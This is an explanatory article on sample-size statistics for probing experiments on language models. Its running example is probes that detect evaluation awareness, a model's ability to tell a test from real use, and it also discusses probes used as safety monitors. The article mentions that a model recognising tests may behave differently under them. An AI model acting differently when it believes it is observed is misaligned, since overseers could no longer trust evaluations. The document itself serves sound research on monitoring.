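# How the number of contrastive pairs changes what probing experiments conclude

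## What a probing experiment on contrastive pairs measures

A probing experiment tests whether a simple classifier can detect some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it, such as whether a statement is true, a request is harmful, or a prompt looks like a test. Researchers run these experiments to find out what language models represent. Developers also use the resulting classifiers to monitor models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls them a standard tool for real-time monitoring because they add almost no computation to running the model.

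Many probing experiments use only a few dozen or a few hundred contrastive pairs. A contrastive pair is two texts that differ only in the property under study, such as a true and a false version of one statement. Studies often use a collection this small to report an accuracy, identify the layer of the network where the property is easiest to read, and plot a trend across model sizes. The number of pairs affects each of these conclusions differently.

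### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The next layer computes its own vectors from these. The model's hidden dimension is how many numbers each vector contains. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with seven billion parameters (the numbers set during training), has a hidden dimension of 3,584.

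A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far a text lies along it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate probe at every layer of several image-recognition networks without changing the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points.

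A probe's score measures how well a linear classifier can read a property from a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio found that probes did better at deeper layers, even though passing an image through more layers cannot add information about it. In the network ResNet-50, the error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, because the later layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A property can therefore be present in a layer despite a low score, and even a high score does not show that the model uses the property.

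There are two common ways to obtain the direction. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The difference of means involves no search. It takes the average activation μ⁺ over the texts on one side of the pairs, subtracts the average μ⁻ over the texts on the other, and uses the result as the direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new text with activation x then gets the score θ·x.

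Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even with unlimited data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where truth lies along one direction and a second, independent feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference from the second feature, while the difference of means still points along truth. The tilt is useful for classifying new texts of the same kind, and the paper gives a corrected score that includes it, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. The correction needs data because Σ must be estimated, and at a hidden dimension of 3,584 it has more than six million distinct entries.

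Logistic regression has a related weakness on small sets. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many input features may overfit, and a probe that can fit random labels measures nothing. A probe with 3,584 weights trained on a few hundred texts runs this risk, which is one reason to use the difference of means instead.

The construction set is the texts used to produce the direction, and the scoring set is a separate collection of labelled items used to test it. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC requires no cut-off between the classes. In most studies, loose references to a probe's "accuracy" are to its AUROC. A value well below 0.5 also indicates separation, but with the classes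 reversed, so some studies report only the distance from 0.5.

Studies of sample size often report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. A learning curve plots performance against the number of training pairs or labels. If the curve flattens before the error reaches zero, the remaining error is the error floor for that model, which more labels do not lower.

### Why the texts come in pairs

Suppose a researcher averaged the activations of true sentences from an encyclopedia and subtracted the average for false sentences from an internet forum. The resulting direction would contain something about truth, but also something about register, length and topic. Pairing is meant to remove the rest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, write the calculation for n pairs as

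v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

where a(x) is the activation of the last token of text x at the chosen layer. Whatever the two texts of a pair contribute equally to that activation drops out of the subtraction. Their pairs state the same task twice, once with wording that suggests a real user and once with wording that suggests an AI evaluator. Wording of this sort, placed around a task text to create the two sides of a contrast, is a framing; some papers call it a wrapper.

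Without matching, a probe can succeed by picking up on surface features such as wording or format. Wu and Wei trained a classifier on only the words and word pairs in 14 public safety datasets, without using a language model, and it reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. Test detection has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separated prompt format from context in a controlled set of 5,733 prompts, on which the best open model scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the study's chat prompts to 0.508 on the controlled set, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had relied heavily on whether a prompt looked like a benchmark question.

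### The evaluation-awareness recipe, step by step

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Later studies reused their method and data.

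The construction set has 203 entries, which the researchers wrote by hand and with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each entry is a direct question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered options. Appending each letter in turn as the answer produces a pair of texts that differ in a single character. The researchers kept an even split between options A and B because otherwise the direction might have encoded mostly the difference between the two letters. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted the average for one side from the average for the other, and scaled the result to length one. Doing this at every layer gave 80 directions.

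The scoring set comes from stages_oversight, a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which is a benchmark of what language models know about their own circumstances. stages_oversight contains 400 items, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that the deployment items are real user requests, such as one for a lecture on the critical path method, while the testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions. Only the construction set is made of strictly matched pairs. The scoring items are unpaired, and their two classes differ in format as well as in label.

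The researchers built the direction from the answer letter alone, but they score an item by projecting the activation of each of its tokens onto the direction and averaging the results. Manek (2026) notes in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that, because of this difference, a higher score does not necessarily mean "more like a test", and the AUROC indicates only how far the two classes separate, not which class scores higher.

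Each layer now has an AUROC. The study reports the highest, and the layer with that score is the peak layer. For the 203 entries, the peak was layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. Sorting the same items by prompt length gave 0.584, sorting them by number of special characters gave 0.598, and using random directions at layer 23 gave 0.517.

That last comparison favors the probe more than it appears to. The same 400 items were used to choose the probe's layer from 80 candidates and to score the probe, while the random directions were scored only at the layer already chosen. A stricter control would also choose the best layer for a meaningless direction. That direction's score under the full procedure is the null score, which will generally be higher than its score at a layer fixed in advance.

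Nguyen and colleagues also built directions from other material, in sets of 157 to 612 entries, and chose the best layer for each in the same way. The AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The largest set, 612 questions about whether factual statements are true, gave 0.795, slightly less than the 203 direct questions did. The kind of pair evidently mattered at least as much as the number of pairs.

The final step is to repeat everything on models of different sizes. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same 203 entries and 400 items to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the distance of the best layer's score from 0.5 and plotted it against the number of parameters. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of anomalous results. Manek applied the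 recipe to 11 models, six of them Qwen, and also measured the relative depth of the peak layer, which is its position divided by the number of layers. Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters, for example, peaked at an AUROC of 0.792 and a depth of 0.97, close to the output. The two studies disagree on the size trend, which is the relation between a probe's score and the model's size.

### Four sample sizes in one experiment

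The size of the corpus behind such a result could be given as 203, 400 or 11, depending on the purpose.

The number of construction pairs determines how precisely the experiment estimates each direction. With few pairs, chance differences in wording do not fully average out. They skew the direction, and the probe tends to be less accurate than the model's activations would allow. These differences can also change the ranking of layers if they affect some layers more than others.

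The number of scoring items determines how small a difference in AUROC the experiment can detect. With 200 items in each class, an AUROC near 0.8 is uncertain by a few hundredths. That is precise enough to show that the probe beats guessing, but it seriously limits the ranking of layers. A model's best few layers often differ by less, so another draw of 400 items could put a different layer on top. Adding construction pairs does not reduce this uncertainty, and repeating scoring items reduces it little. Noël found 395 distinct texts among the 400 items.

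A dataset usually has far fewer distinct templates or framings than pairs, and papers seldom state how many, so the number is easy to overlook. All 203 entries of the running example are variations on one direct question. An accuracy measured on a single template or framing may hold only for that wording, however many pairs share it. The truth dataset of Wu and Wei has 1,151,844 statements generated from only 37 sentence templates, one for each relation such as "was born in" or "is married to". Wu and Wei reserved whole relations for scoring, so the probe is at least tested on templates it has not seen.

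This affects comparisons between models most. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then crossed them to get 36 combinations around identical task texts. He estimated how reliably a score separates four Qwen 2.5 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual design, with one combination and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise that to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. This is because different framings put the models in different orders, and averaging over more items preserves the order the chosen framing produced.

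A trend across model sizes has one data point per model, so using more contrastive pairs can make each point more precise but cannot add points. Manek had 11 models, but comparisons are cleaner within a family because families differ in architecture and training data. The three families had six, three and two models, and Manek drew no strong conclusion about scaling from the family with two. The 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues cover a wider range, but according to Manek, a typical family there has only one or two sizes.

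### Corpus sizes in use, and why many are small

At the bottom of the range, Heidari and colleagues built their directions from 16 pairs taken from an earlier study and applied them to six models. They scored each direction on 200 prompts, half from real conversations and half from an honesty benchmark, and redrew the prompts under ten random seeds. The best layer scored above 0.7 on every model. At the top of the range, Wu and Wei trained probes on up to a million labels.

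| Study | Construction | Scoring items | Wordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | 16 pairs | 200 per seed | real user against AI evaluator | 6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 203 pairs (main set) | 400 | one kind of direct question | 1 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | the same 203 | 400 | the same | 15 |
| Manek | the same 203 | 400 | the same | 11 |
| Marks and Tegmark | sets of up to 10,000 texts | other sets of statements | one template per curated set | 3 |
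| Wu and Wei | 32 to 1,000,000 labels | 36,000 per dataset | 37 templates in the truth set | 20 |

The table uses different units. Each pair contains two texts and yields two labels, so a million labels is roughly half a million pairs, and the 203 pairs in the running example give 406 labels. After conversion to the same unit, the largest construction set is still more than 30,000 times the size of the smallest.

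Researchers still use small sets partly because good pairs take work to make. The two texts in a pair have to differ in the intended property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Heidari and colleagues describe their 16 pairs as matched in style, length and topic, and a person can check that many by eye. The difference of means also makes it easy to stop early, because it returns a direction from any number of pairs, even one, and the calculation doesn't show when there are too few.

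Existing data is a poor substitute. Learning curves on the 14 public datasets that Wu and Wei tested for telltale words could extend to at most 31,623 labels. On half of these datasets, a probe already scored 0.90 or higher with 32 labels, which left little room to observe the effect of more data.

Wu and Wei's datasets show the drawbacks of building contrastive pairs at scale. For the truth set, they took facts from a public database and made each false statement by substituting another subject's answer. This reliably produces a false statement only when a question has a single right answer, so they limited the set to 38 relations and then discarded one. The pairs are closely matched and nobody had to write them individually, but the sentences are monotonous. Spelling cues also remained despite the matching. In two of the relations used for scoring, these cues were enough for a classifier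 that read one statement at a time to reach AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61.

No such database exists for harmful requests, so they had Claude write more than half a million pairs, each a harmful request with a harmless twin. The language in these pairs is far more varied, but the two texts match less closely. The median pair differs in seven words, while the running example differs in one letter. Some words also appeared more often on one side of the pairs. They used a running tally to tell Claude which words to rebalance, but pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the twin by 13,896. A round of edits reduced the excess to 7,377. A later check flagged about 5 percent of the pairs because the label of one of the texts looked doubtful, and these pairs stayed in the dataset.

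## What statistics predicts for a small set of pairs

Elementary statistics predicts the size of the errors from a small dataset before anyone runs a model. These errors affect both the measured score and the direction.

### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a probe would classify a share p of all possible items correctly, and a researcher scores it on n items drawn independently from them. The measured accuracy varies from one draw to the next. Its standard deviation across draws, called the standard error, is

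√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95 percent of draws land within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a true accuracy of 0.8 and 40 items, the standard error is √(0.16/40) = 0.063 and the margin is 0.12 either way. A measured accuracy of 0.8 is then compatible with true values from about 0.68 to 0.92. With 400 items the margin shrinks to 0.04. Because n stands under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of 0.01 would take about 6,100.

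AUROC has a similar margin of error. For an AUROC of around 0.8, the usual approximation gives a margin of 0.04 with 200 items per class, as in the evaluation-awareness studies, and 0.14 with 20 items per class.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0 or 1. If a probe gets 40 of 40 items right, the calculated margin is zero, yet a probe with a true accuracy of 0.93 would get all 40 right about one time in twenty. The margin also applies only to a probe fixed before scoring, not to one picked because it scored best out of 80 layers.

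### Keeping the two texts of a pair together

When the scoring set consists of pairs, n is not simply the number of texts. The two texts of a pair share a topic, a length and most of their wording, so a probe's success on one is related to its success on the other. For n pairs, and so 2n texts, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)(1 + ρ)/(2n))

where ρ is the correlation between being right on one text and being right on its twin. If ρ is 1, the second text adds nothing and only the number of pairs counts. If ρ is 0, the texts are as good as independent. It can also be negative. An unusual topic may push the scores of both texts upward, past the probe's cut-off, which makes the probe right on the positive text and wrong on the negative one.

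Researchers seldom know ρ in advance, but they can avoid estimating it by resampling whole pairs, a form of the bootstrap. They draw n pairs at random from the n available, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting scores.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) used this method on 49 pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same evidence but ask different causal questions, and the evidence bears on only one of the questions. A pair counts as recovered only if the probe labels both prompts correctly. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe recovered 21 pairs, or 43 percent, with a bootstrap interval of 31 to 57 percent. The simple formula with n = 49 gives almost the same range, 29 to 57 percent.

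The study's counts also allow a rough check on ρ. The probe was right on 30 of the 49 prompts whose question the evidence addressed, and on 37 of the other 49. If these successes were independent, the probe would have recovered about 23 pairs. It recovered 21, so the correlation was close to zero and if anything negative. Kong and Li's interval does not include the uncertainty from fitting the probe on one particular development set, because they resampled the scoring pairs without refitting the probe.

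Pairs also have to stay together in cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and scores each fold with a probe fitted on the others. If related texts are in different folds, the probe is tested on texts very similar to ones it was fitted on. Kong and Li's development set has 144 prompts from 18 study scenarios, and they kept all the prompts from each scenario in the same fold.

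Such leakage can lower scores as well as inflate them. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of fitting probes on six language models. One of their datasets, CounterFact, contains factual statements, sometimes several about the same subject. When they split individual statements at random, their own method beat a nonlinear method, xRFM, by 1.94 percentage points at the best layer. When they kept all statements about each subject together, the lead was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.61.

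Both methods improved under the stricter split, the RAPTOR probe by about 1.5 points and xRFM by about 3.4. This is probably because statements about the same subject often have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorised a subject as "true" will misclassify the false statement about it. Contrastive pairs have opposite labels by design, so splitting them across folds can make a probe look worse than it is, and the effect is larger for methods that memorise more.

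### Telling two probes apart

Many conclusions in probing are comparisons: this layer beats that one, or the larger model beats the smaller. If both probes score the same items, most of the items carry no information about which is better. An item that both get right raises both accuracies equally, and an item that both get wrong lowers them equally. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items on which exactly one probe is right. If b is the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

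χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Two probes with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76 on the same 400 items differ by 16 correct answers. If they disagree on 40 items, the split is 28 to 12 and χ² = 16²/40 = 6.4, which is significant. If they disagree on 100 items, the split is 58 to 42 and χ² = 16²/100 = 2.56, which is not significant. A reader who sees only the two accuracies cannot distinguish these cases, so studies that compare probes should publish the number of disagreements or the score of every item.

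With few items, the test can be unable to reach significance at all. If two probes disagree on 10 percent of 40 items, only those four items are informative. The same probe would be right on all four by chance one time in eight. Comparing the models in Kong and Li's study raises a similar problem. The probe recovered 18 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21 on Qwen2.5. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if all 18 were among Qwen2.5's 21, but even then, all three disagreements would fall on the same side by chance one time in four.

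For planning a study, the useful quantity is power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. The convention is to aim for 80 percent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula for comparisons on shared items. Written with g for the gap in accuracy and q for the share of items on which the two disagree, it is

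N = 7.85 (q − g²)/g²

where 7.85 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. A gap of 0.04 with 10 percent disagreement requires 483 items. With 25 percent disagreement it requires about 1,220, and two probes whose errors are unrelated would need about 1,680.

The example's 400 items were therefore slightly too few even in the favourable case, although the result was significant. A test on 400 items would detect that gap about 72 percent of the time. Kotawala found a larger shortfall when comparing two language models on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. The models differed by 0.46 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.049), but the benchmark had only about half the items needed for 80 percent power. Of 40 pairwise comparisons on a public leaderboard, 11 fell short of 80 percent power.

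These comparisons are between language models' answers on benchmarks with thousands of items. Sets the size of those in a typical probing study give less reliable comparisons. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked how often a small part of a benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the whole. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, no method of choosing ten questions gave the right order more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 questions, many methods exceeded 90 percent, including random selection.

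Comparing two probes by AUROC requires a different test from McNemar's, or a bootstrap that rescores both probes on each resampled set. Using the same items for both probes still helps, because errors that the probes share cancel in the difference between their AUROCs.

### Estimating the sample from a pilot study

The planning formula requires a gap and a disagreement rate that nobody knows before collecting data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to get a number from a pilot. They compare two probing configurations, each consisting of a task, a model to probe and a type of classifier. Their procedure has three steps:

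1. Run both configurations on a small dataset and record the gap g between their accuracies.
2. Use a bound from learning theory to find how many training items keep each probe's accuracy within g/2 of the best that its type of classifier could achieve. If both stay within that distance, their order cannot reverse.
3. Add validation and test items in proportion. With four training items for every validation item and every test item, the total is 1.5 times the training number.

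The bound in the second step gives

N = 2 ln(2F/δ)/(g/2)²

Here F is the number of classifiers the probe could become, and δ is the accepted risk of failure, which Zhu and colleagues set at 10⁻⁸. For a logistic regression on the 768-number vectors of the language model BERT, the logarithm in the formula is about 48, so the formula reduces to roughly N = 384/g².

One of their comparisons sets BERT against GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector. The task is to predict whether a sentence is in the past or the present tense. A pilot with 64 test items gave a gap of 0.0344, which is about two items. Half the gap is 0.0172, its square is 0.000296, and 96/0.000296 is about 324,000 training items, or some 487,000 items in all. Pilots of other sizes gave very different answers:

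| Test items in the pilot | Gap in accuracy | Recommended training items |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0344 | 324,563 |
| 256 | 0.0492 | 158,315 |
| 1,024 | 0.0355 | 303,516 |
| 4,096 | 0.0091 | 4,600,037 |
| 16,384 | 0.0320 | 373,513 |

The largest recommendation is 29 times the smallest. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so any error in the pilot's gap produces a larger error in the recommendation. A larger pilot did not reliably help, since the extreme value came from the second-largest pilot. Zhu and colleagues attribute such swings to training runs that ended with a poor classifier.

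They also measured power directly, by repeatedly drawing test items and applying McNemar's test. For comparing BERT with GloVe, 1,024 test items were too few for 80 percent power, but 4,096 were enough with 16,384 training items. Every recommendation in the table was therefore sufficient, but between 10 and 280 times what was needed.

The bound is also a weaker guarantee than it appears, because Zhu and colleagues undercounted the possible probes. A probe with 769 weights, each stored as one of 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ forms, but they used 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the recommendations would be about 350 times as large, far more than their own simulations show to be necessary. The procedure still works as a conservative rule of thumb.

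The paired planning formula comes much closer. With the gap of 0.032 from the largest pilot, it gives a requirement of about 1,100 to 3,800 test items for disagreement rates between 15 and 50 percent, which fits the simulated result. A pilot is therefore more useful if it records the number of disagreements as well as the gap.

Neither formula helps when the two configurations being compared do not differ. Zhu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network on detecting swapped words. The gaps between the two classifiers in the pilot were between 0.007 and 0.022, and the recommended training sets ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 million items. Even 16,384 test items did not separate the classifiers. In such cases, Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating the pilot on fresh samples and, if the results remain almost indistinguishable, concluding that the two configurations are equivalent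 for practical purposes.

### More dimensions than texts

Fitting a probe raises a separate problem when the activations contain more numbers than there are training texts. The 203 pairs of the evaluation-awareness recipe supply 406 labelled points, and Qwen2.5-7B represents each as a vector of 3,584 numbers. Give each point xᵢ an arbitrary label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear probe reproduces all the labels if its weights w satisfy

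w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i

This is a system of 406 equations with 3,584 unknowns. If no point is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every possible set of labels, even random ones. A training accuracy of 1 therefore provides no evidence about the property under study.

Cover's theorem (1965) extends this to larger samples. It gives the number of labellings of N points in d dimensions that a linear boundary through the origin can separate, provided the points are in general position (no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent). All labellings are separable when N is at most d, and exactly half are when N = 2d. In 3,584 dimensions, a random labelling of 7,168 texts therefore still has an even chance of a perfect fit. In the earliest layers, the points may not be in general position. Before the first layer of a Qwen or Llama model, for example, the answer letter "A" has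 the same vector in every prompt, so all texts that end in it become the same point.

Gao and colleagues checked how often real training sets are separable. They took six datasets and the 28 layers of one model, for 168 combinations, and fitted linear classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on training errors. In 152 combinations, or 90.5 percent, they found a classifier with no training errors. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers on CounterFact to all 28 on a set of sarcastic headlines. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, reached zero errors in 144 combinations. Some runs stopped before converging, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic and not as proof. However, unfinished runs can only have lowered the count, because a classifier with no training errors proves that the set is separable.

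Held-out accuracy was much lower. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and ordinary posts, the training posts were separable at 26 of the 28 layers. In the study's main experiment, the RAPTOR probe's best-layer accuracy on unseen posts was between 74 and 79 percent for all six models.

Separability also affects which direction a probe returns. If some set of weights classifies every training text correctly, doubling those weights makes the correct labels even more probable, so logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty on large weights, and the strength of that penalty helps determine the direction. Gao and colleagues gained 3.1 percentage points on average at the best layer by choosing the strength on validation data instead of using a preset value. Two studies with the same pairs can therefore get different results because their software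 had different default penalties.

Their theoretical analysis assumes normally distributed activations and predicts that held-out accuracy depends on the ratio of texts to dimensions. To test this, they trained on subsets of different sizes in 12 settings, and the predicted and measured accuracies had a median rank correlation of 0.86. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since it uses the penalty that gave the best correlation in each setting. The dimension also stayed fixed within each setting, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy depends on the ratio or only on the number of texts.

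The score of a difference of means on the pairs used to compute it is just as uninformative, even though the method solves no equations. Each of the n pairs contributes 1/n of the average, which is enough to tilt the direction toward that pair. Suppose the pairs contain no signal and their noise spreads evenly over 1,000 dimensions. A direction averaged from 100 such pairs would still rank the two texts in the expected order in more than 99 percent of those pairs, but would do no better than guessing on new ones.

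### Noise in a difference of means

The remaining question is how far a difference-of-means direction from n pairs lies from the direction that unlimited pairs would give. Write the activation difference of pair i as

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is the average difference over the whole population of pairs and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i. The estimated direction is the average of the dᵢ, which equals μ plus the average of the εᵢ. If the pairs are independent, averaging divides the noise variance by n. Let V be the total variance of ε, summed over all dimensions. The expected squared length of the estimate is then |μ|² + V/n.

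The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to μ, so the part of the estimate that lies along μ stays close to |μ|. Dividing this by the length of the estimate gives

cosine ≈ |μ|/√(|μ|² + V/n) = 1/√(1 + r/n), with r = V/|μ|²

The ratio r is the noise in a single pair divided by the squared signal. When n equals r, the estimate contains as much noise as signal, and its cosine with the true direction is 0.71. Two directions estimated from separate samples of n pairs agree less with each other than with the true direction, because both are noisy. Their expected cosine with each other is 1/(1 + r/n), the square of the expected cosine between either one and the true direction. Gao and colleagues give the same relation between the two cosines for ridge logistic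 regression.

| Pairs | True direction, r = 5 | True direction, r = 25 | True direction, r = 100 | Two separate samples, r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 203 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The value of r depends on the property and the pairs, and the values in the table are only illustrations. At r = 25, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 230 pairs, and reaching 0.99 takes about 1,230. A lower r means that the activation differences of single pairs point in more similar directions. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that this similarity predicts how reliably adding a direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour.

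A cosine of 0.53 with the true direction is far above chance, since a random direction in 3,584 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Ten pairs can therefore be enough to show that a property is readable but still give a bad estimate of how readable it is. Suppose the true direction would reach an AUROC of 0.80 and the scoring items vary equally in all directions around their class averages. The expected AUROC is then 0.67 with 10 pairs, 0.72 with 25, 0.77 with 100 and 0.79 with 400. The gain of 0.02 from 100 pairs to 400 is hard to detect with 400 scoring items, where the margin of error is 0.04. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the loss from using few pairs can be larger or smaller than these figures.

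The formula also supports using small sets of closely matched pairs, because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two texts' variances minus twice their covariance. If the peculiarities of the two texts have a correlation of 0.9, matching removes 90 percent of the noise, and 16 matched pairs estimate the direction as precisely as 160 unmatched texts on each side.

Mathematical work on related directions supports the 1/n rule. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept, such as striped images, from randomly chosen examples. They proved that the variance of these directions falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows, for several methods including logistic regression and the difference of means, and confirmed it on images, tables, text and multimodal data. However,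 their result treats the concept examples as fixed. A widely used image collection averages about 50 per concept, and adding random examples does not reduce the noise from those 50.

A researcher can estimate r by splitting the pairs in half at random, computing a direction from each half and solving for r from their cosine. The halves must not overlap, because shared pairs would give them shared noise and raise the cosine. Gao and colleagues measured stability by repeatedly dropping a random 20 percent of the texts and comparing the resulting directions. Any two of these subsets share about 80 percent of their texts, and so most of their noise. For a difference of means, the expected cosine is (1 + r/n)/(1 + 1.25r/n), which stays above 0.8 even for pure noise. The lowest layer-averaged cosine they report for the difference of means is 0.93, which by this formula corresponds to a cosine of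 about 0.70 between two separate samples of the full size.

### What the formulas assume

A quantity computed from a stable direction can still be unstable. Concept directions are often used to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's examples for which moving along the direction would raise the model's score for that class. A slight change in direction can change whether examples with almost no sensitivity to the concept count toward that share. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of the TCAV score may therefore fail to shrink as N grows, and they warn that the same analysis could return 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. *α-TCAV* (2026) also distinguishes between the stability of the direction and that of the score. The peak layer, too, can be unstable even when the direction is stable.

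The "true direction" in the formula is only the average difference over the population of pairs. If the two sides of the pairs also differ systematically in length, that average mixes the effect of length with that of the intended concept, and adding pairs only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise.

The most important assumption behind the formulas is that the pairs are independent draws from the population the researcher cares about. Pairs that share a template, an author or a speaker are not independent, because they share some noise that does not average out. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports emotion directions in a speech model, each computed twice, once from each half of a group of ten speakers. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "happy" the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. About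 a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from using the same voices for both. More recordings of the same ten people would not have removed that overlap, but new speakers could.

Shared sources affect scoring in the same way. Kotawala found that four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro were underpowered when every question counted as independent, and six were underpowered after accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects.

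The formula for the cosine extends easily to this case. Split r into a part r_b that varies between templates and a part r_w that varies within them. For K templates and n pairs in total,

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + r_b/K + r_w/n)

Suppose r is 25, and 5 of that comes from differences between templates. With 200 pairs from 10 templates, the cosine is 0.79, whereas the simple formula gives 0.94. Unlimited pairs from the same 10 templates would raise the cosine only to 0.82. With a single template, it cannexceed 0.41, however many pairs the researcher writes.

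The 203 entries of the evaluation-awareness recipe all use the same direct question. Splitting them in half, or resampling them thousands of times, would show how much the direction varies between entries for that question. It would not give an estimate of r_b, because measuring variation between questions requires at least two questions.

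## Experiments that vary the number of pairs in one model

The noise formula gives the expected error of a direction for any number of pairs, but it requires a measured value of r, the ratio of noise to signal in a single pair. Several studies have come close to measuring r by keeping the model and layer fixed, drawing subsets of different sizes from one collection of pairs, and recomputing the direction or probe on each subset.

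### How quickly a direction settles

Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs at layer 13, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these behaviours, and used 250 in the main experiments.

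The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and this overlap raises the cosine. Under the assumptions of the noise formula, the expected cosine between a direction from n pairs and a direction from N pairs that include those n is

cosine ≈ √((1 + r/N)/(1 + r/n))

If the pairs contained no signal, this would equal √(n/N), which is 0.45 for 100 of 500 pairs and 0.55 for 150. The table converts some possible results at 100 pairs into the cosines that matter more.

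| Cosine with the overlapping reference | Implied r | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine with a separate 500-pair reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 31 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

For most of Braun's datasets the correction is small. A measured similarity of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a similarity of about 0.93 with the true direction, so the conclusion still holds. When a dataset's direction converges slowly, the overlap hides much of the error.

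Braun repeated the experiment with 10 to 100 pairs and coloured each dataset's curve by how well its direction worked for steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations to change its output. The datasets with the weakest steering generally converged most slowly. Some of their single-pair differences were nearly at right angles to the average, so their r was large. Braun measured steering on questions that were not used to build the direction, so the link does not come from building and testing the direction on the same pairs.

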